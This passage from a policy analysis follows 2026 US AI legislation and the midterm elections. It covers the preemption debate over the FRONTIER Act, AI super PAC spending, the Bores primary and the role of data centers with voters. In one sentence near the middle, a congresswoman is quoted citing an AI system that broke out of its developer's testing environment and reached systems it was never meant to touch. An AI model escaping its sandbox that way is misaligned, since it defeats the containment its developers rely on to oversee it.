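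By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots might count as a law on development. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act seems to regulate deployment, since it addresses companies that operate chatbots, but a company may be able to stop its chatbot from harming a child only by retraining the model, which is development. Bullock was unsure whether such laws would survive. He was more confident that the draft would preempt Colorado's new AI law and parts of the Texas law that Greg Abbott signed in 2025, including its ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had listed laws against such material among those the draft would preserve, but it meant general laws, and the Texas ban is specifically about AI.

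The Future of Privacy Forum was less alarmed. It expected the freeze to mainly affect the three frontier-model laws and called it "far narrower" than the moratorium, though it agreed that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. Both readings are plausible for laws that mix the two, but there was little dispute that the freeze would affect the frontier-model laws.

### The reactions

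Safety advocates liked the federal rules but mostly opposed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and defended the audits. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that this one did not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Before the draft was released, his group had started running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

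Carson's reaction is a little surprising, because a year earlier he had been open to debating targeted preemption alongside a federal framework, and Obernolte and Trahan were proposing roughly that. Perhaps he thought their wording was not targeted enough, which was also Bullock's main objection. Carson also complained that the draft would turn the minimum for state legislation into a maximum while the technology was moving fast. That would be a reason to oppose even a carefully drafted version.

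Bullock cared most about the laws that states had not passed yet. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are light laws that their supporters meant as a foundation. If AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably be willing to pass stricter ones in 2027 or 2028, and the freeze would have stopped them. States had also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he feared the country might be left with the 2026 rules for a long time. Yet he thought the draft contained by far the best federal framework anyone had introduced. He estimated that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral if the sponsors could show that it replaced the three frontier-model laws and nothing else. His estimate isn't based on a poll, but he knows these groups well, and it suggests that most of them were bargaining over the terms.

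Other members of the 2025 coalition opposed the bill outright. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that it traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That gives the bill's audits too little credit, though they would have done nothing for the people those laws protect. Public Citizen doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce the rules.

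Two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, and two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, joined the sponsors in presenting the draft, but neither party's leadership appeared to support it. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock, who quoted the commission, wondered which bill did. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

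The companies did not support it either. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology firms, attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" and said it might expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. By then Trump had signed the order on testing frontier models that he had postponed in May, but the testing was voluntary.

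### Whether Congress would preempt only frontier-model laws

Shakeel Hashim had bet that the moratorium would have passed in 2025 if it had covered only laws like SB 1047. The Great American AI Act is the closest Congress has come to testing that. It would have left in place the ELVIS Act, state laws against fraud and discrimination, and most of what the governors and attorneys general had defended. The laws that safety advocates had fought for were the most certain to be frozen.

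The draft did not advance in that form, and the House never voted on it. That doesn't settle whether Hashim's bet was wrong, because a freeze on frontier-model laws without federal rules would have faced different opponents. NetChoice and the White House objected to the audits and would presumably have welcomed a freeze without them. But Trahan is unlikely to have sponsored a bill that gave her nothing, and Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat before she agreed. The federal rules therefore brought in some supporters and drove away others, and we can't tell what would have happened without them. The draft's vague wording makes their effect even harder to judge, because it gave unions and children's advocates reasons to oppose a bill that was supposed to be about frontier models.

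Hashim could also point out that this bill, unlike the moratorium, would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

The draft does offer evidence that supporting rules against catastrophic risk doesn't cost politicians votes. If it did, sponsors should leave such rules out of a bill when they want to attract support. Obernolte, who had wanted preemption for more than a year, instead accepted mandatory audits for catastrophic risk to get a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had persuaded her to act. Three Republicans and three Democrats then put their names to the draft five months before an election.

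The political pressure on Trahan was over preemption. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) sent her a letter saying that helping the industry's donors to restrict state laws "would irrevocably mar" her record on digital safety. The critics who paid for the advertisements in her state, including a safety group, similarly said she would do too little to regulate AI.

### Leaving stronger state laws alone

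Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting objections and introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. It kept the frontier-model part of the draft and narrowed the preemption, according to an official statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, now supported it, as did some people who had disliked the first version. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI developers, had been concerned about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing the narrower preemption as one reason.

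Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded much more warmly than it had to the first draft in June. It titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In August a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune (2026) that developers lacked clear legal obligations and that a federal framework would supply them. The safety groups' resistance had evidently depended on how much state law they were asked to give up.

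When the bill was introduced, Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch", according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Houchin was supporting the bill with an example of loss of control, the fear that opponents had mocked most.

By December, federal proposals had moved further away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws. The three were the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from California Democrat Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Bills of this kind can still displace state laws that are weaker than the federal standard or conflict with it.

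New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents illustrates the difference from the June draft. If federal law sets a ceiling, giving developers 15 days to report and barring states from setting stricter rules, New York's deadline is void. If the federal rule is only a floor, New York can keep its deadline, and a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. California could also still require something that no federal law does, such as a safety test before release.

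The sponsors had several reasons to choose a floor. A ceiling was the only thing that Carson, Haworth and Bullock all objected to in June, while they disagreed about the value of the audits. A floor also removes the need to define "development", which avoids the argument over chatbots and the Texas law. Thune had warned that many senators worried about trampling on states' rights, and any bill needed votes from both parties. With a ceiling, Schiff would have been asking the Senate to override his own state's best-known AI law. And from November the Democrats could wait, because they were about to take control of both chambers.

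But a floor gives the industry much less reason to want a federal law. Companies asked for preemption so they could follow one set of rules, and under these bills they would have to follow the federal rules plus any that states such as California and New York added. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, although a federal standard may come as well. A bill that sets only a floor will probably have to pass over the industry's opposition, or at least without its help, and Trump would still have to sign it.

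## The 2026 elections as a test of safety positions

Nearly every senator voted the same way in the 99-1 vote, so it was almost useless for campaigning against any of them. The 2026 elections tested more directly whether supporting rules against catastrophic risk loses votes. From August 2025, technology investors raised money to defeat candidates who wanted strict AI rules, and a rival group soon began spending to elect those candidates. If supporting such rules does lose votes, a well-funded opponent should have been able to show it.

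### The two networks

Both sides worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. By April 2026, it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

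Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation runs Public First, which he set up to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). Carson objected to the idea that his network was simply Anthropic's tool, and said in an interview published by Newsday (2026) that it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check how much each one gave.

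Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The two networks' stated policies are closer than their rivalry suggests. Both favour some guardrails and want to protect children online, and they disagree most about preemption, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

The safety side outspent its opponents in the primaries. By late June, groups that favoured stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups like Leading the Future, according to Transformer figures cited in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

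### The Manhattan primary

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, a wealthy and very Democratic part of Manhattan. On 23 June he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by about 39 percent to 35 percent.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, roughly a third of its spending in the election cycle to that point. Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million to support him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Estimates of Public First's share range from $13 million to $15 million, and the lower figure is consistent with Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks combined. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million.

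So more than twice as much AI money went to supporting Bores as to opposing him. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to promote Lasher (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Including Leading the Future's attacks on Bores, outside groups spent about $18 million to Lasher's benefit and $19 million to Bores's.

Leading the Future said that it supported AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead, and it called Bores's views extreme. It repeatedly said that a competitor of OpenAI was buying him a seat. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals repeated the accusation in debates. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between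 OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores's past work for Palantir, a data analysis company, was a separate problem in a district like this. He said he had quit over its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, donated to Leading the Future.

Bores's rivals evidently thought the complaint about Anthropic's money would work on Democratic voters, and the $19 million in support made it more plausible. Public First's support may therefore have hurt him somewhat. But the complaint was more about a company buying influence than about Bores's position, and voters who objected to that influence had no particular reason to dislike AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

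The attacks on Bores may have backfired. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). The attacks certainly made him nationally known. But Calvin belongs to a safety group, and a little-known assemblyman would normally poll badly at the start of a crowded race. We can't tell how much of the rise came from sympathy, $19 million of support or Bores's own campaigning.

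### What Bores's defeat can show

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Carson said "We win either way", and afterwards Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as the man he had beaten. Nearly three quarters of voters chose one of the two front-runners, both of whom had supported the RAISE Act, so the result is not evidence that supporting it was a liability. It also isn't evidence that the law won votes, because voters who disliked it could not express that by choosing between those two.

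A primary between Bores and an equally well-connected Democrat who had voted against the RAISE Act would have been a much better test. If Bores had lost that race after months of advertisements about the burdens of his law, safety advocates would have had good reason to worry that supporting such laws hurts candidates.

Other factors are enough to explain Lasher's win. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win, and that it is hard to say whether super PAC spending decides any election. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and when asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

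Still, Bores made AI regulation central to his campaign and came within about four points of an opponent backed by most of the local party establishment. That would be surprising if voters were put off by the subject. The result is also evidence that the safety groups' money doesn't make a candidate unelectable, though we don't know whether he would have done better without it.

There is little sign that the attacks on Bores deterred other legislators from regulating AI, as he had warned they would. Illinois legislators passed their own frontier-model law almost unanimously in May, while Leading the Future was attacking him, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after he lost. A legislator might nonetheless reasonably conclude from his defeat that writing a frontier-model law brings $8 million of attacks. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology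 trade group, thought both networks were partly trying to send a signal to other politicians.

A race in Utah the same week was a clearer test in one respect, because the candidate was a Republican defying a Republican White House. Doug Fiefia, whose frontier-model bill the administration had helped kill in February, won his state Senate race after attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. Axios concluded from that week's primaries that "challenging the industry isn't proving politically toxic". The race was small, and Fiefia's win may owe a lot to factors unrelated to AI, but he had made his defiance part of his campaign and Republican voters did not punish him for it.

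### Advertisements about other subjects

Leading the Future often left AI out of its advertising. Before the Texas primary in March, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, though it said he supported investment in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

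The industry's strategists could have advertised Gober's opposition to AI rules, but they seem to have thought that his loyalty to Trump would win him more votes among Texas Republicans. They would have had reason to make the same choice whether voters disagreed with the industry about AI rules or didn't care about them. The advertisement is therefore better evidence that supporting light regulation wins few votes than that supporting safety rules wins many.

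It also makes the results hard to interpret. Gober's voters were never asked about AI, so we can't infer their views on it from his victory, and we couldn't have from a defeat either.

After the primaries, the AI networks largely withdrew from close contests. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the companies had underestimated the public's hostility to data centers and automation. That may be right, but lobbies also support safe candidates to have allies in the next Congress. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the withdrawal. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

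### The November results

The most widely used tally comes from Molly White, who tracks political spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. She counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party (White, *Election results*). Sixteen such races drew money from either industry. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of them, and the side backed by AI and crypto super PACs had lost nine. Across those twelve races, the PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

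These figures are mostly about crypto. The table separates the two kinds of money, using White's amounts for each race.

| Race | Winner | AI money | Crypto money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown (D) | None listed | $64 million for the loser |
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews (D) | $4.1 million for the loser | None listed |
| Wisconsin 1st | Mitchell Berman (D) | None listed | $1.9 million for the loser |
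| Michigan Senate | Abdul El-Sayed (D) | $1 million for the loser | $810,000 for the loser |
| Iowa Senate | Josh Turek (D) | $171,000 for the loser | $700,000 for the loser |
| Texas Senate | James Talarico (D) | None listed | $1.4 million for the loser |
| Maine Senate | Troy Jackson (D) | $810,000 for the loser | None listed |
| Alabama 2nd | Shomari Figures (D) | $960,000 for the loser, from Public First | $200,000 for the loser |
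| Kansas Senate | Adam Hamilton (D) | $81,000 for the loser | None listed |
| North Carolina 1st | Don Davis (D) | $509,000 for the loser, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against the loser, from a group favouring regulation | None listed |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 for the winner, from Public First | $13.9 million for the winner |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | $600,000 against the loser, from Public First; $977,000 for the winner, from Larsen's group | None listed |

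In the nine races that White counts as losses, AI groups spent about $7 million, less than a tenth of the $74.7 million total. Nearly $1 million of the AI groups' money came from Public First, which supports stronger rules. About $2 million came from the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group whose advertisement in Kansas praised AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Most of the total was the crypto industry's spending against Sherrod Brown, so it is weak evidence that voters turned against AI deregulation.

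Leading the Future's only large loss was in South Carolina. Stan puts its spending on the Republican, Darline Graham, at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does. In North Carolina, it helped Laurie Buckhout win her primary, but she lost the general election. Public First did better in Colorado and Nebraska but lost in Alabama. These five results are far too few to compare the two main networks' records.

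Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either Public First or Leading the Future lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety rules, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's.

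### Leading the Future's account of its record

Leading the Future preferred to count the winners it had supported. In April it told Fox News about a string of primary victories while announcing $1.5 million for three more Republicans. According to the article on Lieu's website, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who lost.

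Both records are less impressive than they sound. Two of the three Republicans in the April announcement already had Trump's endorsement, and all three were running in reliably Republican districts. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same practice of backing likely winners at Fairshake, the main crypto network. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

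The two networks also won and lost some primaries, which such totals do not show. In March, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Axios still judged that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026)).

### The Democratic wave

Democrats won eleven of the twelve races in the table, so the party's success explains nearly all of these results without AI as a factor. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. He did not think it was "the AI election", and he saw no sign that AI had decided people's votes, except in some local contests.

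Large donors to Republicans did badly in the elections whether or not they cared about AI laws. Elon Musk, for example, gave more than $445 million to Republican causes, including more than $200 million for the Senate race in Texas, but Talarico still won there (Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*).

Safety groups had successes too, but the wave makes those equally hard to interpret. Tomorrow Together, a political committee that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centers, won all six races it entered. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that record but says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, even though the Center had reason to claim a larger effect.

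### Data centers

Voters were much clearer about data centers than about AI rules. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 measures and counted 46 wins for that side. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community.

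*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Brown's advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Andrews called hers "Data Center Darline". Even Leading the Future's biggest defeat, in Andrews's race, therefore came in a campaign about data centers rather than safety plans for frontier models.

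People opposed data centers mostly for local and financial reasons. In an OpenAI-funded TrueDot survey of 1,952 voters, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15 percent named harms from AI. A Democrat could promise to stop a data center without having a view on whether AI might help somebody make a biological weapon.

Campaigning on data centers may not have helped the candidates who did it most. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against the facilities, which made it hard to stand out. That is plausible, though candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message.

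### How much AI mattered to voters

Surveys gave very different answers about AI's importance, largely because they asked different questions.

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a factor in the vote for Congress | 56 percent said crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centers were crucial | About one in four said yes |
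| TrueDot, for OpenAI | The most important issue in the vote | 3 percent chose data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove the vote | 1 percent chose AI, the lowest of the options |

TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if they aren't given an easy way to say it didn't.

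The NBC figure therefore probably overstates AI's influence. In the same poll, about 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. The lowest figures probably understate AI's influence, since voters who care about several issues can name only one as the most important. TrueDot's results call for some caution because OpenAI sponsored the poll, but its random split is a sound method, and Cygnal found even less influence.

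Many voters were critical of the AI industry even though they gave the issue low priority. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In a March NBC poll, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. According to Rogelberg, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

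This fits Anton Leicht's February 2025 claim that people favour safety rules but don't rank them among their priorities, but it fits less well with the stronger claim that supporting such rules loses votes. A candidate who attacked an opponent for wanting to regulate AI companies would have been defending an industry that most voters distrusted, which may be why Leading the Future's spokesman talked about guardrails.

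David Krueger, an AI researcher and safety advocate who founded Evitable, argued in a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page that the midterms "weren't really about data centers" and that voters wanted a pause on AI itself. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, described focus groups that give this view a little support, since some participants feared surveillance as well as higher bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard a vaguer concern from people who felt the world was spinning "less and less in their control". Neither Buchanan nor Mamo reported voters asking for safety plans or audits, and the exit-poll questions were about AI and data centers in general, not about catastrophic risk.
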